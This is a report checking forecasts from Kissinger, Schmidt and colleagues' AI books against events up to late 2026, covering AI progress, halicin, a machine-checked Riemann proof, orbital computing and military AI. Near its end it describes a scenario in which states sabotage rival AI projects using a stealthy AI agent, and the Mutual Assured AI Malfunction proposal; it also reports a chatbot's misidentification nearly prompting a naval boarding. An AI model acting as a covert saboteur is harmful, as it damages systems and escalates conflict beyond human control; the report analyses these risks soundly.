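# "The Age of AI" and "Genesis": the AI forecasts of Kissinger, Schmidt and their co-authors, checked against events

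## The two books and how their forecasts can be checked

*The Age of AI* (2021) and *Genesis* (2024) are about how artificial intelligence (AI) would affect knowledge, war, diplomacy and relations between states. Henry Kissinger, the American diplomat, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, wrote the first with the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher and the second with Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft. Many of their forecasts are firm enough to check against events up to December 2026, but others are so hedged that no event could contradict them.

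### The authors and Kissinger's route to AI

Kissinger taught history and government at Harvard for two decades before he became national security adviser and secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford. He continued to advise American presidents until he died in November 2023 at 100, according to his publisher's author page (Hachette Book Group, *Henry A Kissinger*). Schmidt was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011 and its executive chairman until 2018. Kumar notes in a review of the 2021 book that Huttenlocher was the first dean of the Schwarzman College of Computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Mundie was formerly Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer.

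Kissinger took up the subject of AI in his nineties. His essay *How the Enlightenment Ends*, published in The Atlantic in June 2018, recalls a conference on transatlantic affairs three years earlier at which he nearly skipped the session on AI. The speaker described a program that would soon challenge the champions of Go, a board game more complex than chess. The speaker insisted that nobody could have programmed such skill in advance and that the machine had acquired it by playing against itself. In the following months, the program, AlphaGo, beat the world's best players. Kissinger wondered whether humanity might go the way of the Incas when they met the Spanish. He knew he lacked technical competence, so he organised informal discussions with acquaintances in technology and the humanities, which left him more worried.

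His essay raises three worries that also appear in both books. AI may misread its instructions because it lacks context. It may change how people think and what they value even when it does exactly what they asked. And it may reach the right answer without being able to explain how, a problem known as opacity. The essay also makes a forecast with a date, which is rare in Kissinger's writing on AI. It says driverless cars were "likely to be prevalent on roads within a decade".

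### What the books cover, and when they were written

*The Age of AI* introduces AI to readers who know little about it. Its central question, according to Air University's review, is how AI will change human experience. The book explains basic terminology and goes back to Greek and Roman antiquity to show how faith and reason each once gave people their picture of reality. A chapter on global network platforms covers what happens when people bring a non-human intelligence into everyday activities. The book then discusses security, including cyber weapons and mutual restraint, and ends with human identity. Nye (2021), a scholar of international relations, read the book as saying that the age of AI had already begun and warning that AI would challenge the primacy of human reason.

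*The Age of AI*, by Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, came out in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Its main examples were specialised systems: a program that won at chess with moves no grandmaster had conceived, another that found a new antibiotic, and AI pilots that beat experienced humans in simulated dogfights. Language AI was a minor part of most users' experience then, and a reader could easily go a day without conversing with a machine. Their Newsweek essay of the same month, *Machines Don't Blink* (2021), described text and email applications that tried to complete people's sentences.

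*Genesis* (Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt, 2024) is more ambitious and less tidy than *The Age of AI*. Its title page also credits Eleanor Runde, and the historian Niall Ferguson wrote the foreword. The first three chapters, "Discovery", "The Brain" and "Reality", place AI in the history of human inquiry and compare machine with human intelligence. The next four cover politics, security, prosperity and science, and raise the question of whether people would surrender their free will to a machine that always chose correctly. Kirkus Reviews (2024) mentions a long section on how to live when nobody needs to work. Corporate power is another large theme, and Coleman's *AI at the Crossroads of Geopolitics and Governance* singles out the danger that a few companies will become more powerful than governments. The eighth and last chapter, "Strategy", is about how humans and AI might live together.

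*Genesis* was published on 19 November 2024, a year after Kissinger's death and two years after chatbots came into public use. Some of the text was therefore older than its publication date, and Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, posted on 31 December 2024, blames the delay for descriptions of current AI that were already out of date. November 2024 is still the fair date from which to score the book's forecasts, because Schmidt and Mundie could revise the text until then. Anything already commonplace by that date does not count as a prediction, even if Kissinger wrote it two years earlier.

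### Some basic concepts

Machine learning is the technique behind nearly every system in the two books. Engineers give a program examples or a chance to practise, along with a measure of success, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until it does better, without step-by-step instructions for the task. AlphaZero, the chess program that Kissinger discussed in 2018, started with only the rules of chess and surpassed human masters after playing itself for a few hours. Engineers can't simply look up its strategy, because the program learned it through play and no one wrote it down.

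A large language model applies the same technique to text. Engineers train it on an enormous body of writing to predict what comes next, and that skill is enough for it to answer questions, summarise documents and write computer code. ChatGPT is a chat service built on such models. Training adjusts numbers in the model called parameters, or weights. Some companies keep the weights private and sell access to the model, while others release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

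Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do a very wide range of intellectual tasks as well as people can. In 2018, Kissinger used a looser definition, calling an AI "generally intelligent" if it could carry out tasks in multiple fields. A chatbot that translates a letter and then corrects a computer program easily meets that definition. Superintelligence commonly means a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human at almost everything, but *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie, 2024), a Foreign Affairs essay adapted from *Genesis*, describes it as a hypothetical AI "more intelligent than a human". AI might meet this looser definition years before it meets the stricter one, so a forecast about superintelligence could come true under the first while still failing under the second.

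### Sorting the statements

Only some of the sentences in the books can turn out right or wrong. A forecast is a statement that something will happen, or probably will. *The Age of AI* makes one, without a date, when it lists fields from education and manufacturing to politics and art and states that AI's characteristics "will disrupt and transform them all". A conditional forecast applies only if something else happens first, so it can't be checked until then. In the Foreign Affairs essay, for instance, the balance of power gives way to an "uncharted disequilibrium" if AI becomes a practically independent political and military force.

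Recommendations need to be treated separately from forecasts, because a government's decision to ignore good advice doesn't show that the adviser forecast badly. Kissinger's 2018 proposal for a presidential commission on AI is a recommendation, and so are the authors' later proposals for talks with China. *Genesis* also contains many open questions, such as whether people could place networked AIs "on a spectrum of good to evil", and these can't be marked correct or incorrect.

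The remaining sentences use "may", "might" or "could". They can be read in many ways, and no outcome refutes them, because an event that could happen might still not happen. Forecasts that give a numerical probability avoid this problem because they can be scored. A standard measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not. Someone who gave it a 5 per cent chance scores about 0.90 if it happens and 0.0025 if it does not. Both could honestly have written "this could happen", which would have hidden their disagreement.

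Even a forecast that says "will" needs a date and a threshold before it can be checked. Without a date, it can never fail, because the event could still happen later. If the threshold is missing, people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the event has occurred. Kissinger's remark about driverless cars has a date, the middle of 2028, but whoever checks it must still decide what share of traffic would make them "prevalent".

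The reviewer at Bayesian Investor complained that *Genesis* is "frustratingly abstract and vague", citing the remark that "we might become extinct" and a passage about the "days leading up to the arrival of the first superintelligence". The reviewer found the second suspicious because it assumes that superintelligence will arrive on an identifiable day. The reviewer also found it hard to tell whether Kissinger and his co-authors consider human extinction worse than the end of democracy. The complaint is largely fair, although the same reviewer thought the book mostly right about AI being a big deal and found its discussion of future war clear and novel. In the book's defense, a strategist who warns a government of what might go wrong is not estimating probabilities, and a warning that works prevents the event it describes. But if the book's forecasts are warnings of this kind, they don't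 show foresight when one of a dozen possibilities comes true.

Five verdicts cover the cases that remain.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Borne out | The event has happened, on the scale and by the date that the wording implies |
| Partly borne out | One part of the forecast has happened and another has not, or a weaker version of the event has |
| Contradicted | The date has passed without the event, or the opposite has happened |
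| Too early to judge | The wording is testable, but its date or condition has not arrived |
| Too vague to judge | People who agree on all the facts could still disagree about the result |

Most of the important forecasts in the two books depend on a chain of causes. Each step is worth checking separately, because a predicted event can happen for reasons quite different from the ones the books gave.

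### A worked example: data centres in orbit

In their Foreign Affairs essay, Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie explain why countries will struggle to tell who is ahead in AI. They write that developers already train the largest models on networks cut off from the internet, and that some executives expect the work to move into bunkers with their own nuclear reactors. Data centres are already being built on the ocean floor, they add, and soon "could be sequestered in orbits around Earth."

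The sentence is too vague to judge. "Could" rules nothing out, "soon" has no date, and it is unclear how much hardware counts as a data centre. The passage is about concealment, and "sequestered" refers to computers in orbit that rivals cannot inspect.

A testable version of the forecast could be that by the end of November 2029, five years after the essay, some company or state will operate at least one megawatt of AI computing in orbit, continuously and for practical work. A megawatt is small for a data centre on Earth, and five years is a generous reading of "soon". Whether anyone uses the orbit to hide their work is a separate question. Kissinger and his co-authors might have chosen other numbers, but setting any numbers in advance is better than deciding afterwards what they meant.

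AI hardware already works in space. On 2 November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite carrying one Nvidia H100, a processor common in data centres on the ground. Starcloud used the processor to train a small language model on the works of Shakespeare, Quartz (2026) reported. Schmidt, whom Starcloud lists as chief executive of the rocket company Relativity Space, called this "a seriously cool achievement", but he now has a business interest in launches, so his enthusiasm is weak evidence. According to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, a Chinese constellation of 12 working satellites has run Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

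Google followed on 1 October 2026 with a prototype for its Project Suncatcher. At the end of that month, *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) announced the first AI response from one of Google's own data-centre chips in orbit, a haiku written by the open-weight model Gemma 4. *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (Stanciuc, 2026) explained that the satellite carries four chips but generates at most one kilowatt, so it can run only one chip at a time, for about 20 minutes. Its peak power is a thousandth of the one-megawatt threshold.

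The plans are much larger. Google intends to launch two linked satellites in 2027, and Jewett (2026), in *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*, reported a contract for a later mission on a New Glenn rocket. Lango (2026), in *Google Is Moving AI Into Orbit*, puts that mission in early 2029 and gives each satellite roughly the capacity of a full data-centre rack. SpaceX wants to launch a million satellites. The US Federal Communications Commission, which assigns radio frequencies, approved the plan on 25 November 2026, and six days later Nvidia announced a computing platform for the satellites, as Wall (2026), in *The heart of Starmind*, reported. The deadlines are lenient. According to Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, SpaceX must have one satellite up by November 2033 and a tenth of the total by November 2035,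 so it could meet both deadlines and still miss a test date in 2029.

The attraction of orbit is continuous sunlight for power. *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*, a Google Research paper, found no obstacle in basic physics and no insurmountable economic one, but listed heat, fast links to the ground and reliability as serious problems still to solve. Launch costs also have to fall before large systems become economical, and lenders worry because nobody can repossess a chip in orbit. Radiation can silently corrupt a chip's memory, and Google's ground tests suggest this is a greater problem for training models than for running them. This counts in particular against the scenario described by Kissinger, Schmidt and their co-authors, who expected rivals to hide the development of new AI, which depends on training.

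It is too early to judge the forecast against a threshold of one megawatt by November 2029. If the authors meant only that somebody would soon run an AI model on a satellite, that happened in about a year. So far, there is little evidence for the secrecy they suggested. SpaceX sought permission through a public filing, and Google published its satellite's poem. A military programme would be quieter, so the lack of known cases does not rule out secrecy, but the companies building these satellites have talked about cheap power and said almost nothing about hiding.

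## Forecasts about AI's abilities and human knowledge

### How fast AI would improve

When Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher wrote *The Age of AI*, the best-known language model was OpenAI's GPT-3. In an exchange printed with the book, GPT-3 answered philosophical questions about itself by saying that it could understand things but had no conscience or independent thought. The three men counted its humanlike text among AI's "mere first steps". In *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*, published in The Wall Street Journal the same month as the book, they went further and wrote that GPT-3 already met Alan Turing's standard, under which a machine counts as intelligent if people cannot tell its behaviour from a human's.

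They were equally plain about AI's limits, writing that it made mistakes a child would avoid and could not reflect on what it found. It could do only what its code allowed and pursue only the objective it was given. It could handle only the kind of input its designers had planned for, so a translation program could not interpret a picture. That last limit soon disappeared, and ordinary chat services now accept both text and pictures.

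"The Age of AI" is vague about how fast AI will improve. It predicts "dramatic increases" in ability, whether these take "five, ten, or twenty-five years", so nothing that happens before late 2046 can prove it wrong. The same passage contains an arithmetic mistake. It estimates that the largest language model known to the authors had a ten-thousandth as many connections as a human brain, and says that doubling every two years could close the gap in less than a decade. But a ten-thousandfold increase takes a little over 13 doublings, or almost 27 years at that rate. To close the gap in ten years, models would have to double in size about every nine months. Shortly before, the book predicts a millionfold increase in fifteen to twenty years, which needs a doubling every nine to twelve months, so the authors may have had the faster rate in mind and written down the slower one. The book also warns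 that size is not intelligence, so even correct arithmetic would not have shown when AI would gain any particular ability.

Schmidt gives dates more readily when he speaks. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* in December 2021, he said that computers would begin to set their own objectives in "fifteen years or so". *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech’s holy grail* (Smith, 2025) reports that in July 2025 he called it reasonable to predict AI "savants" in every field within five years. The 2021 book used the same word, without a date, for programs that far exceed people in one specialism. At Harvard in December 2025, he said AI would start learning on its own within four years, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself*. He added that many people expected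 "AI mathematicians in the next year".

| Schmidt's statement | What he expected | Implied date | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Computers that choose their own goals | About 2036 | Too early to judge |
| July 2025 | AI savants in every field | Mid-2030 | Too early to judge |
| December 2025 | AI that learns on its own | End of 2029 | Too early to judge |
| December 2025 | AI mathematicians (a belief he reported) | End of 2026 | Borne out |

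The forecasts for 2036 and 2029 concern different milestones, so the second is not the first brought forward by seven years. An AI could improve itself while pursuing only a goal that engineers gave it, or pick its own problems without being able to retrain itself. To illustrate an AI that picks its own problems, Schmidt described a computer told simply to work on physics, which decides to tackle dark energy and dark matter and solves them in a way nobody can follow.

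Mathematics in 2026 came close to the second half of that picture. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them produced from a single prompt. That is enough to bear out the forecast about mathematicians. But a prompt is still an instruction, and solving a given problem does not show that AI can choose one. Schmidt did not define what would count as reaching the 2029 milestone. A model that writes some of the code for training its successor would meet a loose reading of "learning on its own", while a strict reading requires a system that decides to train itself and does so without engineers.

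### Passages in "Genesis" that were already old

One passage in *Genesis* illustrates the complaint that the book described AI as it used to be. *Genesis* predicted phases when machine intelligence "may feel eerily similar to the intelligence of the animals". Bayesian Investor replied that this was plausible for the best systems around 2021 or 2022, but that by the end of 2024 they seemed more like human children. Such comparisons are loose, since a language model can draft a contract and no animal or small child can. But the criticism is sound, and the passage should not count as a successful prediction.

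The other passage concerns "groundedness", meaning a reliable relationship between a machine's internal picture and reality. *Genesis* describes it as a recent concern of researchers, while the reviewer thought people had increasingly treated it as solved since 2022. The reviewer's view is too generous to AI. When Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher asked ChatGPT in 2023 for six references on Kissinger's thoughts about technology, it gave one real title with the wrong date and made up the rest.

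In August 2024, a Publishers Weekly reviewer made nearly the opposite complaint, that *Genesis* leaned on speculation and gave too little space to AI's well-documented limitations. Both critics could be right, because a book can lag behind current systems and still offer too little evidence for its predictions about later ones.

### The charge that the first book was advertising

Meredith Whittaker, an AI researcher at New York University, and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, wrote the most hostile review of *The Age of AI*, criticizing both its picture of the technology and its authors' motives (The American Prospect, 2021). They argued that recent progress owed less to new ideas than to computing power and web data, which had revived decades-old techniques. A few large companies held both resources. The resulting systems, they wrote, were brittle and biased, and bore "no resemblance"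 to the nearly divine thing the book described. They also argued that AI was not inevitable, because the public could refuse it, and campaigns against facial recognition and the surveillance of workers had already had some success.

They also argued that the book treats the big technology firms' AI as critical national infrastructure, proposes remedies that would enrich those firms, and gives reasons not to regulate them or break them up. They saw it as a companion to the work of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired and which had recommended $40 billion of federal investment in AI. By their count, most of the book's examples came from Google or companies it owned, while Microsoft was represented by its racist chatbot Tay and Facebook by its flawed content moderation. Race, gender, labour and the climate impact of large AI systems, they wrote,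 were largely absent.

The first argument was a mostly fair description of the systems of 2021, although the reviewers passed over the book's own remarks on childish errors. But it failed to predict what followed, since later systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics and, at least in that field, resemble what the book described. The point about resources still holds, because an ability can be real and still come from enormous computing power. The dispute over inevitability is harder to settle, because widespread adoption shows what people and companies chose but not whether they could have chosen otherwise.

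Schmidt could forecast correctly and still profit from being believed, so the accuracy of his forecasts does not settle the charge that he had a conflict of interest. Readers in 2021 had good reason to know that he used to run Google, whose programs he was praising. The same caution applies to the book's main example from outside Google, the antibiotic halicin, which came from MIT, where Huttenlocher was a dean.

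### Halicin and the missing explanation

The authors' central forecast about knowledge has four steps, each leading to the next: AI finds results that people could not, people cannot see how it did so, they accept the results anyway, and their own reasoning weakens. *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, a 2023 Wall Street Journal essay by Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, sets out this forecast most fully. The authors' favourite evidence for the first two steps was Halicin.

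At the Council on Foreign Relations, Schmidt said that the scientists wanted to go through 100 million compounds. He explained that one network generated candidates and another graded them by how much they differed from existing antibiotics. Kissinger interrupted to say that the researchers "didn't know why" the drug worked.

Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) give a different account in the original paper, *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*. They first tested 2,335 molecules on the bacterium *E. coli* and used the results to train a network that estimates, from a molecule's structure, whether it will stop the bacterium growing. They then applied the network to a library of 6,111 compounds already under investigation as drugs. Of the 99 highest-ranked compounds that were not in its training data, 51 stopped growth in the laboratory, compared with two of the 63 lowest-ranked.

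The first network ranked halicin 89th. It was an existing compound that other researchers had studied as a diabetes treatment. The team chose it because its structure differed from those of the training molecules and a second network predicted low toxicity. The team then searched 107 million molecules, tested 23 and found eight other antibacterial compounds. Schmidt had conflated the two searches, described a ranking as an invention and misstated what the second network did.

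The first link still holds. Four of the five other models the team tried ranked halicin 273rd or lower, so testing only their top 99 compounds would have missed it. Halicin also worked in mice, clearing a gut infection from all four treated animals within 96 hours.

The second link is much weaker. *The Age of AI* says that even after the discovery, humans "could not articulate precisely why it worked". Yet the paper, published 21 months before the book, gives a mechanism. Bacteria maintain a difference in acidity across their membrane as part of their energy supply, and halicin collapses it. Stokes and colleagues found that the drug weakened as they made the surroundings less acidic, and that a fluorescent dye that responds to the membrane's voltage behaved as the explanation predicted. The word "precisely" makes the book's claim slightly easier to defend, since the paper offers only a hypothesis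 about how halicin uses iron. But the book doesn't mention that the researchers had looked for an explanation and largely found one.

This confuses why the drug kills bacteria with why the network ranked the molecule highly. Ordinary experiments can answer the first question, but the answer to the second lies in the large set of numbers the network learned.

AI can also help with the first question. MIT CSAIL's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria* describes a compound, enterololin, that Stokes's laboratory found by conventional screening. A generative AI model then predicted within minutes which protein complex the drug attacks. The researchers bred resistant bacteria and found mutations in the genes for that complex. Two other kinds of genetic experiment also supported the prediction. The work took about six months, compared with the usual 18 months to two years. According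 to ContagionLive (2025), the study appeared in Nature Microbiology. People made the discovery and AI suggested the explanation, which is the reverse of the order Kissinger feared.

### A proof that people can check but not yet follow

The 2023 essay contrasts AI with Enlightenment science, which advanced step by step, "with each step testable and teachable". It says the truth of generative AI would need to be justified by "entirely different methods" and might never become as absolute. Mathematics now offers a clear test of this claim.

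On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, and it limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, rather than as an ordinary paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more than all the Lean code humans have written.

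Independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof-checking programs had accepted it. As Torres recounts, they had four things to establish:

- that the formal statement in the code matches the hypothesis as mathematicians understand it;
- that the code compiles;
- that it proves that statement and no weaker one;
- that it does not exploit a bug in the checker.

The Lean community then declared "full confidence" in the proof, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

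So the proof meets the "testable" half of the essay's standard, and more strictly than most human proofs do. Nobody has to trust Claude, because the checkers apply fixed logical rules and would reject a bad step whoever wrote it. The proof is still justified by deduction, though carried out by machine, which contradicts the forecast of "entirely different methods" in the case of mathematics.

The "teachable" half of the forecast has not yet come true. Checking a proof establishes that its conclusion follows, but a person can know this without knowing why the conclusion is true. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a mathematician almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. On 25 November, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean*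 (2026) reported that a complete human explanation was still missing.

Kissinger and his co-authors were right to expect a gap between knowledge and understanding like this one, but its cause differs from the one they gave. The 2021 book, as quoted by Kumar, describes AI's logic as "nonhuman and, in many ways, inscrutable to humans". The Riemann proof is hard to understand chiefly because it is long. Readers can inspect every step, and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

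The 2023 essay predicts that the mystery of how these systems store and retrieve knowledge will challenge people "for the indefinite future". Researchers in a field called interpretability try to work out what a model's internal numbers represent, but they cannot yet trace in full how a large model reaches an answer. The forecast is right about the present, but the rest of it cannot be tested because "indefinite" sets no end date. The second link is partly borne out, because the models remain opaque but people can often explain or check their output.

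### Trust and the loss of skill

Kissinger and his co-authors stated the third link firmly, writing in 2023 that the "seeming perfection" of a model's answers "will produce overconfidence in its results". They were referring to automation bias, the known tendency to trust a machine's answer more than one should. They reasoned that fluent text without an identifiable author or sources lacks the cues readers usually use to judge a claim. The invented references show how this could happen. Kissinger was well placed to spot articles he had never written, but a student looking for sources would have had to check each one.

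People can accept an answer without being overconfident. Mathematicians who accept the Riemann proof before they understand it, for example, are relying on a check that deserves their trust. To measure automation bias, a researcher has to give people some wrong answers and compare their errors with those of people who work unaided. If 20 per cent err alone and 50 per cent err after bad advice from a machine, the advice has added 30 percentage points. The essay's forecast is too vague to judge because it includes no such measure, group of users or date. Its wording would fit a single credulous student or an entire profession that stopped checking.

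Kissinger called the fourth link his "deepest concern" in the 2021 lecture. He said many great discoveries came from people who grappled with a problem for years and worked through improbable alternatives. He worried that AI would make answers so easy to get that people would be tempted to leave the final conceptual thinking to it. The 2023 essay said that critical thinking, writing and design abilities "may atrophy". This is a warning, so it gets no verdict.

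It could be turned into a forecast, for example that doctors who use diagnostic software for a year will then do worse without it than they did before, while colleagues who never used it will not get worse. The comparison group matters because performance can change for reasons unrelated to AI. It also matters whether people lose a skill or never acquire it. An experienced doctor might recover with practice, but a student who let a chatbot write every essay would have to learn the skill for the first time. Some losses may be acceptable. Kumar asks whether people have already forgotten how to read maps, which matters little for most drivers but is serious for a soldier who has lost the satellite signal.

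The mathematics of 2026 offers mixed evidence. Alpöge's proof took months of repeated work with Claude, guided by his own expertise, and it has left mathematicians with years of explaining to do. Most of OpenAI's results needed only one prompt each, which required far less of the person who typed it. On the day Alpöge released his proof, a 940-page draft of another appeared, written by a human, Alessandro Masullo. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. These readers delegated part of their critical reading, but they used AI to question an argument, which is close to the habit of interrogation that the 2023 essay recommends.

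### Companions for children, and a new religion

Two smaller forecasts follow from the idea that people will defer to AI, the first of them about children. In 2021 Schmidt imagined parents buying an intelligent toy, "a bear, or whatever", that becomes their child's best friend and then learns things that are false or that the parents have forbidden. The book describes a future assistant as "babysitter, tutor, adviser, friend" and adds that people may come to prefer such assistants because other humans are more disagreeable.

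Most of this is phrased as possibilities or questions, but one sentence firmly predicts that "children will grow up with machines" that in many ways act as human teachers have. Growing up takes years, and a child born in the month the book appeared turned five in November 2026, so it is too early to judge the effects of a whole childhood with such a companion. Sales of talking toys would not show these effects, because a child can own a toy and ignore it. The important claim is about friendship and dependence, and testing it requires following children for years and comparing them with others who grew up without such machines.

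The second forecast is that people may come to accept AI on faith. The 2023 essay warns that an apparently omniscient instrument which nobody understands "may trigger a resurgence in mystic religiosity", and compares this with the obedience that twentieth-century ideologies commanded. Kissinger and colleagues write in *Genesis* that AI's opacity might bring back "a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority". In 2021, Schmidt asked whether people would rebel against a superior thinker, fight it or invent a religion for it, and said he did not think anyone knew. *The Age of AI* also allows that some people may reject AI entirely, as the Amish reject much modern technology.

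None of these remarks is strictly a forecast. Even if they were worded with "will", testing them would require some way to tell worship from heavy use, since a person may consult a chatbot every morning without revering it. The Riemann proof is at least a case where a machine gave experts an enormous and unexplained answer. They ran it through several independent checkers, and Aaronson expects that they "won't be satisfied" until they understand it. But mathematicians have unusually good tools for checking answers, and someone who asks a chatbot how to live has no comparable tools.

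## Forecasts about war and military strategy

### Machine speed and launch on warning

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. In that time the country under attack has to detect the launch, confirm it and decide what to do, so an officer who sees a warning has only minutes to check it. Under a policy called launch on warning, a government fires its own missiles once its sensors report an attack, before the enemy can destroy them on the ground. A false alarm could therefore start a nuclear war.

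Schmidt told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2021 that launch on warning was the main military worry in *The Age of AI*. He called such arrangements "automatic weapon systems", which is inexact, because a person still gives the order under launch on warning. But he argued that one could lead to the other. AI speeds up an attack, so the defender has to respond faster, until people are too slow to take part and a computer makes the decision. If the computer has misread the evidence, it starts a war that nobody chose. Kissinger and colleagues titled their Newsweek excerpt "Machines Don't Blink", a reference to backing down, which somebody has to do for brinkmanship to be survivable. They proposed that rival powers agree on ways of "maximizing decision time" in a crisis, a proposal Gardels quotes at length in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*. This report gives no verdict on the proposal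 because it is a recommendation rather than a forecast.

AI had barely entered nuclear command by late 2026, at least in the United States. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes American early-warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators still interpreting what the sensors report. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) says that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, apart from some work such as protecting command networks from hackers. Schmidt was fairly relaxed about the existing systems. According to Jaworek's report of a talk Schmidt gave at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an arms-control organisation, he thought the systems' floppy disks made them hard to hack, though modernisation would end that protection.

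Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reported that the Pentagon wants AI to reduce confusion in missile defence. The system would combine radar, satellite images, video and intelligence reports into one picture and attach a level of confidence to each warning. It would have to show results within five seconds of receiving new data, and preferably within two, according to InternetUA's *Пентагон хоче ШІ для ППО, який аналізуватиме ракети й дрони* (2026). Its purpose is to help crews shoot missiles down, and a mistaken interception is far less dangerous than a mistaken retaliation. But the specification also provides for links to automated command systems, so fewer people could later stand between warning and response. The United States and China have both said that humans should control nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear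 Command* (2026) adds that this principle means little until states turn it into working safeguards.

Conventional targeting is much further along. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, described software meant to do this. The Israeli magazine +972 reported that people spent about 20 seconds authorising each attack in Gaza proposed by an Israeli program called Lavender. Schmidt and Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeated that figure in *America Isn’t Ready for the Wars of the Future* (Milley and Schmidt, 2024).

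The closest AI is known to have come to starting a war involved a factual error and had little to do with speed. In 2026 American forces in the Middle East prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Officials called off the operation when they found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes one of CNN's four anonymous sources as saying the report "almost started a war". *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) adds that military planes were already in the air.

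Keating calls this a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but CNN did not establish how the analyst had used the chatbot. In 1983, by contrast, the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov disbelieved a warning system that had mistaken light reflected off clouds for American missiles. Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person is willing to doubt the machine. The analyst was not even under the time pressure a president would face after a missile warning.

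No computer has started a war, but the forecast that one "could" is too vague to judge. The firmer claim, that AI would leave people less time to decide, has partly come true. Decision times have shrunk in conventional targeting but, so far as is publicly known, not in nuclear command.

### The AI security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state arms for its own safety and frightens its rivals into doing the same. "The Age of AI" (2021) traced the problem to the difficulty of measuring AI. American and Soviet negotiators could count missiles and warheads, but nobody can count AI this way. Gizmodo's review highlighted the risk to deterrence, which works only if each side can predict what the other will do.

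The Foreign Affairs essay of November 2024 describes how competition over AI could lead to sabotage. In its account, leaders believe that even a small lead in AI could decide a future conflict. Whoever first obtains superintelligence may want to keep others from obtaining it, and will assume that rivals think the same way. Nobody can check who is ahead, because a larger model is not always better and a single breakthrough can reverse the order. Companies and states may stop publishing research, or publish false results to mislead competitors. Each side then assumes the worst and chooses "speed and secrecy over safety". One may eventually sabotage the other, perhaps with an AI agent that damages a program as stealthily as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

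The authors cite a precedent for the secrecy from 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that British and American scientists had stopped publishing on atomic fission. He correctly inferred that the United States was building a bomb. The example also shows a weakness of secrecy, since the silence meant to hide the project revealed it to him.

Doubt about a rival can lead two developers to race even when both would rather pause together. Suppose a joint pause is worth 3 points to each and a race is worth 1. Racing while the other pauses is worth 2, and pausing while the other races is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival pauses, then pausing is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Pausing is better only when *p* is above one half, so both developers will race if each thinks the other probably won't pause.

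In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Schmidt and Alexandr Wang turned the sabotage scenario into a policy proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They would begin with espionage and covert interference and could escalate to open cyberattacks or even physical strikes on data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought that this already described the position of the major powers, and they wanted governments to make it more stable, for instance by agreeing which projects are intolerable and by building data centres far from cities.

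The main objection is that deterrence needs a line that both sides can see. Progress towards superintelligence is gradual and happens inside buildings, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. Schmidt had made this case himself four months earlier, when he and his co-authors wrote that any apparent lead in AI "may be illusory". A state that cannot tell how close its rival is may attack a harmless project or wait too long.

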